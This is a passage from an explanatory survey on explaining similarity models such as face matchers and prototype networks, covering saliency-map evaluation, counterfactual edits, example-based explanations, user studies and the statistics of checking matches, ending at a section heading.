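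Such a map would show the difference between models A and B, since it would highlight the face for one and the office for the other. It can also help explain mistakes. Lu and colleagues examined two cases where a face recognition model wrongly matched people who looked alike. The maps marked the nose and mouth as similar and showed no strongly dissimilar region.

Researchers disagree about whether to hide parts of one photograph or of both. In an example from Plummer and colleagues, a model rates two garments as similar if both have a special button or if neither does. Covering one button lowers the score, but covering both leaves it high, so the results seem to conflict. In their tests, changing only one image generally produced better maps. Lu and colleagues also change one image at a time, because a face matcher may match two unrelated faces when both are masked.

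Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, do the opposite. They divide the face into 13 areas with names such as "nose", remove the same area from both photographs and compute:

change = original score − score without the area

If the score falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when both noses are hidden, the change is 0.15, which means the noses had made the pictures more similar. A negative change would mean they had made the pictures less similar. The method also adjusts for size, because removing a cheek changes more of the picture than removing an eye. Hiding both noses tests how well the rest of the two faces match. Hiding only one is also legitimate, but it tests whether the faces still match when the other nose has nothing to be compared with.

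The map also depends on the explanation method's settings. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". The map highlighted the wheels when their masks left 10% or less of the picture visible, and the body of the car when they left between 20% and 90% visible. Meijer and Bos suggest that the model may take wheels for parts of a bicycle when little else is visible. Both maps came from the same model and the same pair, so either map alone gives a user incomplete information. They recommend trying several settings, but this takes time. One method for faces, xFace, needs 2,260 runs of the model for a single map, according to *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025).

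Two separate maps also don't show which part of one picture the model compared with which part of the other. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains that the score multiplies the two embeddings together, so the contribution of a feature in one input depends on the other input. If the matching number in the other embedding is zero, the feature adds nothing. The survey therefore recommends methods that score pairs of features, as BiLRP does. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) develops such a method for images and captions, and cites earlier user studies as evidence that people need to see these pairings to understand complex models.

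### Checking whether a map is right

A convincing map can still be wrong, since a method that coloured in the middle of every face would produce attractive maps without using the model. Lu and colleagues checked for this by replacing the network's trained numbers with random ones. CorrRISE then produced nonsense, as it should if its maps depend on what the network has learned.

Deletion and insertion tests measure whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the output. In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels starting with the highest-ranked and plot the model's score. If the map is accurate, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so an accurate map produces a large area.

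Plummer and colleagues used both tests on a model that judges how well clothes go together and on one that compares animals, removing or adding 1% of the pixels at each step. For clothing, RISE did best, with a deletion score of 46.8 and an insertion score of 61.2. Sliding a small mask across the picture gave 50.6 and 57.1. For animals, RISE had the best insertion score, but another method, LIME, had the best deletion score.

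Lu and colleagues instead progressively removed pixels from a whole set of photographs and measured how accurately the face recognition model still verified people. On a standard set, CorrRISE had a deletion score of 23.3, compared with 34.4 for a simpler adaptation of RISE. The test included only pairs showing the same person, so it did not measure how well the maps explain a rejection.

A good average also does not guarantee that the map for a particular pair is right, and a map can do well without being very informative. Williford, May and Byrne, in *Explainable Face Recognition*, note that the area around the eyes and the nose dominates the similarity between almost any two faces. A map that always highlighted these areas would pass many deletion tests, but a user would not learn from it what was special about a particular match.

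The most serious problem is that a face with a grey square on it is unlike the photographs the network learned from. The score may fall because the square hides something important or because the square itself disrupts the network. The deletion test cannot distinguish these causes, since it damages the picture in much the same way as RISE does when it makes the map, so the same distortion can affect both the map and its grade.

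Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* by changing the embedding instead of the picture. They train a second, smaller network to break embeddings down into many "concepts", recurring patterns such as a texture or a type of collar. To measure a concept's importance, they subtract it from each of the two embeddings separately and add the resulting changes in the similarity score. If removing stripes from the first embedding lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.70, and removing them from the second lowers it from 0.80 to 0.65, the importance of stripes is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25.

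Roberts and colleagues measured how unusual the altered embeddings were compared with normal ones, using artificial collages of small pictures. For each of six vision models, subtracting a concept produced less unusual embeddings than covering or blurring part of the picture did. With one of the models, the average score was 0.65 for subtraction and between 1.06 and 1.71 for the different ways of covering or blurring, where lower means less unusual. A linear formula based on the importance of the concepts could also recover most of the variation in the original similarity scores.

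These are good results, but the method starts from embeddings the network has already produced, so it can show that stripes raised the score but not how the network got from pixels to stripes. Someone also has to look at examples to work out what each of the formula's 1,500 concepts means.

### Editing the face

Realistic edits can avoid the problem of grey squares. Williford and colleagues used software to replace one region of a face, such as the nose or the eyebrows, with newly generated skin and features, leaving the rest unchanged. If a face matcher treats the edited face as a different person, the difference must lie in that region, and the researchers can test whether a saliency map highlights it. They call this the "inpainting game".

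In the game, a method receives photographs of a person and of the lookalike, and must mark the pixels that distinguish them. The researchers then copy the marked pixels from an edited version of the person's photograph into the original. If the method has found the right pixels, the matcher switches to the lookalike's identity. With one matcher, the best method caused this switch in 81.6% of cases when it was allowed to mark up to 5% of the unaltered pixels by mistake. At a limit of 1%, its success rate fell to 43.8%. Even the best method was therefore often unable to pick out the altered region cleanly.

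The explanation could also include an edited photograph. A user might see the original pair, which the system matched, next to a version with a different nose, which it rejected. This is a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the output would have changed if part of the input had been different.

Finding such an edit is not always possible. Williford and colleagues started with 3,648 test cases, but only 543 were usable with the matcher just described, mainly because most edits did not change the face enough for the matcher to classify it as a different person. For many pairs, no change to a single feature would reverse the verdict. The editing software may also alter skin tone or lighting along with the nose, in which case the effect of those changes would be wrongly attributed to the nose.

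*Explainable Image Similarity* (Livieris, Pintelas and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "counterfactual" for a second heatmap, not an edited image. Its method, based on a technique called Grad-CAM, measures how sensitive the model's output y is to each part of the model's internal representation of the image. The counterfactual map uses 1 − y in place of y. This reverses the sign of every sensitivity, so the map shows the parts that counted against the original output. The map may be useful, but producing it does not involve changing the image and running the model again.

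### Saying what the pictures share

A saliency map shows which part of an image is important but not what about that part is important, which was the problem with the ring and the necklace. Plummer and colleagues therefore built SANE, a system that adds a word such as "golden" or "striped" to the map.

SANE chooses the word by combining estimates of how likely the attribute is to be present in the image, how well its location fits the saliency map, and how much it tends to matter to the model in general. The word doesn't have to be the most obvious description of the picture. It can also differ between the two images, as when the ring matches because it is "black" and the necklace because it is "golden".

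In one example, SANE attributed the match between a dress and a pair of black leggings to the dress being white. The researchers recoloured the dress and ran the model again. Most other colours lowered the score, as the explanation would suggest, but black, the colour of the leggings, raised it. So "white" was a reasonable but incomplete explanation.

Other attributes are harder to edit. To remove "striped", Plummer and colleagues found several images without stripes that were otherwise as similar as possible in their labelled attributes, and averaged the results. Removing the attribute that SANE had named lowered the score by 11.8% for clothing and 24.1% for animals, compared with 6.3% and 8.5% for a random attribute. However, choosing attributes from a single ranking used for every pair lowered the score for animals by 22.0%, so most of SANE's advantage there came from knowing which attributes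 matter to the model in general. The attribute SANE names may therefore tell us more about which attributes generally affect the model's scores than about how it treated a particular pair of animals.

Explanations in full sentences are even easier to read, but they are also easier to produce without any knowledge of the model. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two faces and explain its verdict in words. To create the training texts, they had a language model describe each face, told it whether the faces belonged to the same person, and asked it to write an explanation. VerLM therefore learned from texts written to justify a known answer. Its explanations were then scored by how closely they resembled other texts of this kind, so a high score means that VerLM writes like its examples. To find out whether a feature it mentions, such as the jawline,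 affected its verdict, someone would have to alter that feature and see whether the verdict changes.

### Showing other pairs

Another option is to show users more pairs that the model treats the same way. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, call these analogies. Their method searches a dataset for pairs whose members are about as far apart, according to the model, as those of the original pair. It also looks for pairs whose members are related in a similar way to the original two, and for pairs that differ from one another.

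The analogy method was tested on text and tables, not images. In one example, a language model gave a distance of 0.38 between the sentences "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard". One of the analogies paired a sentence about a man at a keyboard with one about a guy playing hackysack, at a distance of 0.40. This suggests that the model's distances depend more on whether someone is playing than on what they are playing.

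Varied analogous pairs help users rule out possible reasons for a model's output. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues imagine a model that finds two patients similar. If the analogous pairs also share a disease but come from very different social backgrounds, then social background is probably not the reason. The same approach could expose model B. If the system showed several other pairs with scores near 0.90, and they all contained two different people in the same office, users would soon see the problem.

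Every example in an analogy is a real input, with no parts masked or generated, which is an advantage. But nobody controls how the examples differ. If everyone in the dataset who was photographed in the same office was also photographed in the same light, the analogies cannot show whether the office or the light mattered. Users have to identify the common factor themselves, and they may choose the wrong one.

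### Can people predict the model?

All the tests so far compare an explanation with the model, so they do not show whether people learn anything from it. Researchers can test this by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output from what they have been shown. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, counts an answer as successful if it matches the model's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. A participant who recognises the bird but does not foresee the model's mistake has therefore failed to simulate the model.

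Users' success at predicting a model's verdicts is weak evidence that they understand how it decides, since they can often guess the verdict by recognising the face. Suppose a face matcher and a user are each right about 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90%, of pairs. A fair test therefore needs a control group that sees only the images, to measure what the explanation adds.

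Plummer and colleagues ran such a test with 59 people aged 14 to 50. Each question showed three images, and participants guessed which of two the model had rated as the better match for the third. There were 50 sets of images, and each person answered 10 questions. Separate groups saw different kinds of explanation, and one group saw none. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What participants saw with the images | Clothing: correct | Clothing: found it helpful | Animals: correct | Animals: found it helpful |
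|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random saliency maps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| RISE saliency maps | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Most likely attribute of the image | 62.5% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 69.2% |
| Attribute chosen by SANE | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Random maps and SANE attribute | 65.8% | 75.0% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| RISE maps and SANE attribute | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

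The first row comes closest to a direct test of an input display. People who saw only the images predicted the clothing model's output somewhat better than chance and the animal model's slightly worse than chance. Their own judgments of which animals looked alike were evidently a poor guide to which ones the model treated as similar.

Saliency maps lowered participants' accuracy for clothing from 66.0% to 56.7%, although everyone who saw the maps found them helpful. Plummer and colleagues suggest that people may have misunderstood why the model had highlighted particular regions. For animals, the maps raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.8%, which is still close to guessing. Accuracy was higher with SANE's attributes than with the images alone, at 68.9% for clothing and 61.3% for animals. Adding RISE maps to the attributes raised accuracy slightly for clothing and lowered it for animals.

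The study was far too small to settle the question. If everyone answered all 10 questions, there were 590 answers for the 14 accuracy figures in the table, or about 42 for each. With 42 answers, a group whose true accuracy is 60% could easily score between 45% and 75%. The apparent harm from saliency maps on clothing could therefore be due to chance. The improvement from 42.0% to 61.3% on animals is more suggestive, but it is also not statistically significant by the usual standard, and answers from the same person are not fully independent.

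No replication is known, and newer studies of similarity models often measure something else. In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) asked 61 people to compare two explanations of a face match: an ordinary heatmap, and one that coloured named parts of the face by their similarity according to the model. Participants preferred the named parts by 78% to 12%, and several said this was closer to how they compare faces themselves. One dissenter objected to translating the model's methods into human terms "if it's less accurate as to what it's actually doing".

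That objection is good, since the study measured plausibility, not faithfulness. A separate question is whether heatmaps help people judge for themselves if two faces match. The answer depends on how well they can already compare the faces.

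## When does showing past examples give the whole reason for a decision?

Past examples can come close to a complete explanation for a system like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores labelled examples and gives each new case the label that most of the closest examples have. This rule is short enough to print next to the data. A face matcher's display leaves out the rule that turns two photographs into a verdict, which is too long to fit on a screen.

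### Voting by the nearest cases

Suppose a program identifies a bird from its beak and wing measurements by a vote among the three closest stored birds (k = 3). It measures distance as √(beak difference² + wing difference²). A new bird has a beak of 12 mm and a wing of 70 mm.

| Stored bird | Beak | Wing | Distance from the new bird | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 73 | 3 | sparrow |
| B | 16 | 70 | 4 | finch |
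| C | 15 | 74 | 5 | sparrow |
| D | 18 | 78 | 10 | finch |
| E | 20 | 85 | 17 | finch |

The three closest birds are A, B and C, and two of them are labelled "sparrow", so the program reports "sparrow". A user with this table and the rule can work out this answer without knowing what a sparrow looks like. The table explains mistakes equally well. If bird C was a finch that someone mislabelled as a sparrow, the user can see that this label decided the vote.

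The user can also work out what the verdict would have been for different measurements. For a beak of 18 mm and a wing of 76 mm, the closest birds would have been D, C and B, and the verdict would have been "finch". Unlike a display of two photographs and a verdict, this display therefore meets both Hempel's demand for a law that entails the outcome and Woodward's demand for answers to what-if questions.

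The user needs to know k as well as the neighbours, because with k = 5 the finches would win by three votes to two. Showing only A, B and C also doesn't prove that the program has no closer bird stored, and it leaves out bird D, which mattered in the what-if case. With a million birds, most users would have to trust the search, although anyone with access to the collection could repeat it.

Exact file matching is simpler still, because there is no threshold to choose and no collection to search. A program that looks for duplicates reports "identical" if two files contain the same bytes in the same order. The two files and this rule determine the verdict, and changing one byte in either file would reverse a verdict of "identical". But the user needs the files themselves, because a photograph saved again with stronger compression may look the same on a screen even though its bytes differ.

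### When a network measures the distance

Most photographs have no beak lengths recorded with them, so a designer might have a neural network turn each picture into an embedding and let the program find the closest embeddings. A vote among the neighbours would still decide the result, and deleting one neighbour could still change it. But the user could no longer work out from the pictures why those neighbours were the closest. Similarly, an officer comparing a camera still with a watchlist picture can't work out from the pictures why a program matched them.

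Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, call neighbours like these "decision evidence" and describe two problems with them. Neighbours chosen by the distance between embeddings have often been irrelevant to the prediction, though newer networks do much better. Even with those networks, a "meaning gap" remains, in which the neighbours have the same label as the new case but do not match people's overall sense of what is similar.

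Their remedy is to train the network on human judgments too. A non-expert had sorted pictures of skin lesions into 47 groups, and one version of the training pulled images from the same group closer together. The neighbours should then look more alike to people. But the distance is no easier to follow than before, and a user who sees an obvious likeness may be too quick to assume that the network measured it.

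*Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, defines an explanation as information that people can use to verify an output, and does not probe the model's reasoning. By that definition, neighbours that help a doctor check a diagnosis are an explanation even if nobody knows why they were close to the patient's case.

Voting by neighbours can also reduce accuracy. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested it on sentences from news articles, some of which contained propaganda. Using embeddings from the language model BART, the vote had an F1 score of 0.67, while an ordinary classifier built on BART scored 0.75. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best score.) Their own system, which compares each sentence with a small set of learned examples, also scored 0.75.

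### Comparing parts of a picture

The best-known system of this kind for images is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues built to identify 200 species of bird (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). It learns ten prototypes for each species, each an embedding of a small part of a bird, such as the head. During training, the researchers replace every prototype with the closest patch from a photograph of that species, so that each prototype can be shown as a picture.

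For a new photograph, the network computes a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each with its own embedding. It then finds the patch closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of about 3.9, and 0.3 gives about 1.5. In the example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, so looking like a Brewer's sparrow lowers a photograph's total for the clay-coloured sparrow.

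Chen and colleagues stress that these explanations "are actually used during classification". This is true of the arithmetic, since changing one prototype's score would change the total. But there are 2,000 prototypes, and a user normally sees only a few of the strongest matches, which may not be enough to guarantee the verdict. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) calculates which comparisons would guarantee a network's verdict. The resulting explanations were so large that people arguably could not interpret them.

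Even a complete list would not explain the similarity scores. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out that the display makes sense to people only if patches that are similar for the network also look similar to a human, and vice versa, and they tested both directions.

In the first experiment, the researchers took photographs in which the network had matched a bird's head with a prototype of a head. They changed selected pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see. The network then gave its highest score for that prototype to another part of the picture, such as the bird's stomach. It still named the right species, so a user checking only the species would have noticed nothing.

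In the second experiment, the researchers compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. The trained networks gave high similarity scores to compressed test photographs of these species but much lower scores to the uncompressed originals, although the two versions look almost the same. Nothing in the matching patches showed users that compression mattered.

The stomach result depends on deliberately designed noise, so it is weak evidence of how often such mismatches occur. The JPEG result is more worrying because pictures from different sources, such as two hospitals, could easily differ in this way. Hoffmann and colleagues ask for caution with prototypes but do not reject them. They urge particular caution in medicine, where people are less able to spot an absurd match than they are with birds. Training on altered pictures made the networks more robust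 but less accurate.

The evidence may not even come from the patch that the display marks. *Keeping Parts Honest* examines vision transformers, in which every patch exchanges information with every other, so the embedding of a bird's head also contains information about its wings and the background. When the researchers computed the embedding of each marked region without the rest of the picture, the accuracy of a transformer version of ProtoPNet fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and retraining raised it only to 54.3%. When they painted over the marked regions in plain colour, the model still assigned those regions 83.7% of their original evidence.

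Researchers have proposed several repairs. A single patch doesn't show whether the colour or the shape matters, so *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several patches for each prototype. A user might then notice that they are all the same shade of blue. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users help split prototypes that mix different features. For example, one prototype for artificial birds became two, one for a red wing with a leg and one for a leg alone.

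*Keeping Parts Honest* fixes this with a model that computes the evidence for each part, or pair of parts, from only the pixels of that part or pair. The model reached 91.9% accuracy on the birds. When the researchers removed parts from the pictures, the effects matched the contributions the model had assigned to them with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. No competing model exceeded 0.34.

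This largely settles where the evidence comes from, but not why one wing counts as similar to another, which still depends on the embedding. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) objects to part-prototype networks for a similar reason: they work entirely with embeddings, so users cannot verify that a prototype stands for what they think it does.

### Examples from a twin

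Another approach leaves the opaque network as it is and adds a second system to find examples. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call this a twin-system. In their example, a network predicts the price of a house, and a nearest-neighbour program searches the same training data for similar houses to show the user. The idea dates from the late 1990s, but Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct systems that fitted their definition.

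The twin has to weight each feature by how much it affects the network's predictions. One early method sets a feature to zero, records how far the prediction moves and averages this over the training data. If setting a house's size to zero moves the predicted price by $200,000 on average and setting the number of rooms to zero moves it by $20,000, size gets ten times the weight in the search.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared several methods and got the best results with their own, which multiplies the activity of each neuron in the network by the strength of its connection to the predicted class. A neuron with an activity of 5 and a connection of 0.1 contributes 0.5, while one with an activity of 2 and a connection of 2 contributes 4. When the method searches for examples, it therefore favours those that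 resemble the new case on the second neuron, although the first is more active.

With this weighting, the twin's predictions come closer to the network's. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) treat this as evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. It is some evidence, but two systems can give the same outputs for different reasons, as the matchers that relied on the face and the background did.

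The network also doesn't look up any houses when it predicts a price. The houses shaped it during training, but deleting the twin and every stored house afterwards would not change the predicted price. Deleting bird A from the bird classifier, however, would have brought in bird D and changed the verdict to "finch". A user could see the same kind of display in both cases. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) requires that an explanation construct the prediction, not rationalise it afterwards.

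Keane and Kenny are fairly open about this limitation. They classify the twin's examples as after-the-fact evidence for an output and say the approach works only if the extracted weights are faithful to the network. A good twin might still serve as the kind of approximate model Páez recommends, but users would have to see how it behaves across many cases, which one similar house does not show.

### What people make of the examples

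In *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), 32 people without technical training looked at cards with different kinds of explanation for tasks such as predicting diabetes or identifying a bird. Participants found similar examples intuitive. The examples did not show how the system decided, but participants' minds "automatically made up such a process by themselves" as they compared the cases. One participant said that people also decide by comparing similar images. Another, aged 33, had thought diabetes unlikely until reading about a similar person who had it, and then came to trust the prediction "on an emotional level".

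The cards were mock-ups with no real decision process behind them, so the study could not measure how wrong participants' guesses were. But people could believe that a system compared this case with the examples shown, whether it was a nearest-neighbour classifier, a prototype network or a twin. That belief would be true of the nearest-neighbour classifier, true of the prototype network with the qualifications above, and false of the twin.

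Das and colleagues tested whether people could predict the decisions of their propaganda detector. Those decisions depend on how close a sentence is to 20 learned prototypes, so the examples are connected to the decision, though more loosely than in ProtoPNet because the prototypes are not themselves sentences. Participants saw the training sentence closest to each of the five most influential prototypes, then predicted the model's decision. They were right 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% when they saw random sentences and 40% for guessing.

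The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The percentages appear to include people who said they could not tell, who made up 8% of responses with the chosen examples and 23.3% with the random ones. Among those who answered, about 54% (50 out of 92) were right with the chosen examples and about 56% (43.3 out of 76.7) with the random ones. The chosen examples seem to have made people more willing to answer but not more accurate. People also did better when the model was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%), so some of them were probably judging the sentence themselves.

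In a second task, participants had to say whether a sentence contained propaganda. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. After seeing the model's verdict and its examples, they were right 84% of the time when the model was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong. Both studies used just 20 test sentences, half of which the model got wrong.

A twin's examples can also make mistakes look better. In two experiments with 349 people, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed a network's readings of handwritten digits, some of them wrong. Participants who saw a twin's examples rated the wrong readings as more correct than other participants did. They may still have understood the network's mistakes. If a network reads a sloppy 6 as a 1, a stored 1 that looks much like that 6 may show why the mistake was easy to make, but the risk is that users will then accept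 the 1. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that studies have found that explanations based on examples often increase reliance on a system even when its predictions are wrong.

*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only one study that tested prototypes with clinicians. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the predictions of a model based on ProtoPNet, and then with its explanations too. The explanations made them more confident but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them.

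More faithful examples might help people predict a model's decisions, but the evidence is limited. In a pilot study with 33 people, *Keeping Parts Honest* reports that participants correctly predicted the new bird model's decisions 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for an older prototype model and 38.4% for a heatmap. With so few participants, the gap between the two prototype models could easily be due to chance.

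The choice of examples can affect how well people judge a classifier's output even when the classifier did not use those examples. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, studied people who had to accept or reject a network's identification of a bird. They cite an earlier experiment in which users who saw only neighbours from the predicted species accepted 81.5% of the wrong answers, because those neighbours looked like the bird. In their own study with 60 people, they instead showed one neighbour from each of the five species that the network ranked as most likely. This raised users' accuracy from 54.55% to 64.58%. The extra pictures gave people alternatives to compare with the bird, although the network had not used them to identify it.

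## What can a user who checks the evidence establish?

Pictures can help people judge a system's answer even when the system did not use them. The neighbours from five bird species helped in this way. The two photographs in a face match, by contrast, are the system's real inputs, but a user who compares them can draw only some conclusions about the system.

| Claim | Can one user establish it by checking one case? | Other ways to establish it |
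|---|---|---|
| The right data went in | Yes, if the display shows exactly what the model received | The system's records |
| The system made a gross error | Yes, usually without much skill | Automatic checks of the input |
| This output is correct | Probably, if the user is good at the task | An independent source, such as a fingerprint |
| The model relied on certain features | No | Changing those features and running the model again |
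| The model will do well on other cases | No | Many randomly chosen cases |
| The model treats groups alike | No | Many randomly chosen cases from each group |

An officer doesn't need to be good at comparing faces to notice that the camera image shows a poster on a wall, or that a clerk has attached a child's picture to an adult's watchlist entry. Deciding whether two pictures of similar-looking men show the same man is much harder, and the value of that check depends on the officer's skill.

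### Why a check cannot identify the mechanism

A user who agrees with a match may feel that the system has reasoned sensibly. But agreement is no evidence of how the system reasoned, and this is easy to prove. Let x be the pair of photographs, v the verdict, m the mechanism that produced it, and j the user's judgement, such as "same person". The user sees x and v but not m. Once x and v are fixed, the probability of each judgement is therefore the same for every mechanism:

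P(j | x, v, m) = P(j | x, v)

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives:

P(m | x, v, j) = P(m | x, v) × P(j | x, v, m) / P(j | x, v) = P(m | x, v)

The user's judgement does not change the probability of any mechanism. For example, suppose an engineer thinks a system is equally likely to compare faces or backgrounds, and either kind of system would match a certain pair of office photographs. A careful user who sees this pair has a 95% chance of agreeing with the match, whichever kind of system reported it. If the user agrees, the probability that the system compares faces is (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95), which is still 50%.

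Despite the proof, a pair and its verdict can contain evidence about the mechanism. If the system matches a photograph taken in an office with one taken on a beach, it probably does not rely on backgrounds alone. If it matches two obviously different people in the same office, it probably does not rely on faces alone. In both cases, a system that relied on faces and one that relied on backgrounds would probably have given different verdicts. Most correct matches are less informative, since almost any working system would have reported them.

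### How sure can the user be of a match?

A user's acceptance is evidence that a match is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the user would accept a wrong one. Suppose a system shows users its top candidate for each of 1,000 searches, and half of these candidates are true matches. If users accept 90% of the true matches and 20% of the false ones, they accept 450 true matches and 100 false ones, so about 82% of the accepted matches are right.

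A search of a large database makes the task harder because it returns the faces that most resemble the person in the picture, so even the false candidates are lookalikes. If users accept 40% of these false candidates, they accept 200 false matches along with the 450 true ones, and only about 69% of the matches they accept are correct. The display does not show the thousands or millions of faces that the system passed over, so users may underestimate how easily such a search finds a stranger with the same face shape.

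The share of true matches among the candidates can matter even more. If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates are true matches, and users accept 90% of those and 20% of the false ones, they accept 90 true matches and 180 false ones, so an accepted match is right one time in three. Users cannot tell from the photographs which of these situations they are in. They need test results for the system, or at least a record of how earlier matches turned out.

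When a system is very accurate, a user's disagreement can be weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates are true matches, and users again accept 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. They reject 99 true matches and 8 false ones, so about 93% of the matches they reject are correct. If the users' judgement were final, there would be 101 mistakes (the 99 wrong rejections and the 2 false matches they accepted), compared with 10 for the system alone. A rejection still raises the probability of a mistake from 1% to about 7%, which may be a good reason to look for other evidence before arresting anyone.

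### What many checks add

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen matches reported by a system and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all its reported matches were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the general rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication: after n cases without one, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n.

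This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches only 60% of false matches, 300 clean checks put the error rate below about 1% / 0.6, or 1.7%. The true rate could be higher still if most of the mistakes the reviewer misses are lookalikes and the system produces many of those.

Future cases also have to resemble the ones in the sample. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models often achieve impressive accuracy under training conditions and then fail unexpectedly in use. The model may change too. Hatherley (2025) describes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* a doctor who enters identical findings for two patients, one before a software update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. After such an update, the reviewer's 300 checks are evidence about the previous version of the model.

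A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a minority. If 60 of the 300 matches concern people from one ethnic group, finding no errors in the sample only puts that group's error rate below about 5%. To put it below about 1% for every group, the reviewer would need about 300 error-free cases from each. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, similarly argue that people and AI systems working together can do very well on average while widening the gap in error rates between groups.

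Users who see only reported matches learn nothing about the ones the system missed. Two systems could each report the same 300 matches, all correct, even if one missed 10 wanted people who walked past the camera and the other missed 1,000. Their users would see exactly the same displays. To count misses, testers have to know who walked past, for example by sending volunteers whose pictures are on the watchlist past the camera.

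A user who checks varied cases can detect a shortcut from the pattern of errors, which is rarely possible with a single case. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 matches in which both photographs have the same background and 200 in which the backgrounds differ, and finds 30 mistakes in the first set and 1 in the second. The system probably relies on backgrounds, or on something that goes with them, such as the camera or the light. The reviewer could change only the background in some of the pairs to help determine which.

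This works only if the shortcut sometimes leads to a wrong answer. If every office photograph in the collection shows the same woman, a system that matches offices will make no mistakes on them. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, say that people usually discover shortcuts in medical image classifiers only once the system starts to misclassify images.

### When the user cannot judge the answer

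Most people can at least try to compare two faces, but for many other tasks the data do not let the user judge the answer at all. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) borrows conditions from research on group problem-solving. For one person to convince the others of a correct answer, the group needs a shared system of concepts and enough information to solve the problem. Those who could not solve it themselves must know enough to recognise a solution, and the person who has the solution needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

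Predictions often fail the condition about information. A judge might see every entry in the file that a system used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the file does not contain the answer, because the event has not happened. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical data, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The lender could not have determined from the applications which borrower would default.

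Other displays fail because the user cannot interpret them. A patient looking at their own breast scan sees the same pixels as the radiologist but cannot tell whether a white patch is a tumour. Some questions, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful, have no demonstrably correct answer.

Waiting for the outcome does not always reveal a system's error. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues describe a system that has learned to diagnose more serious cancers in people who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the system overestimates the danger for that neighbourhood. A surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused harm, the patient recovers, and the case looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

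In all these cases, users can still find mistakes in the displayed data, such as a wrong date of birth or another patient's scan. But if they find none, they have learned little about whether the output is correct.

### Relying on tests instead

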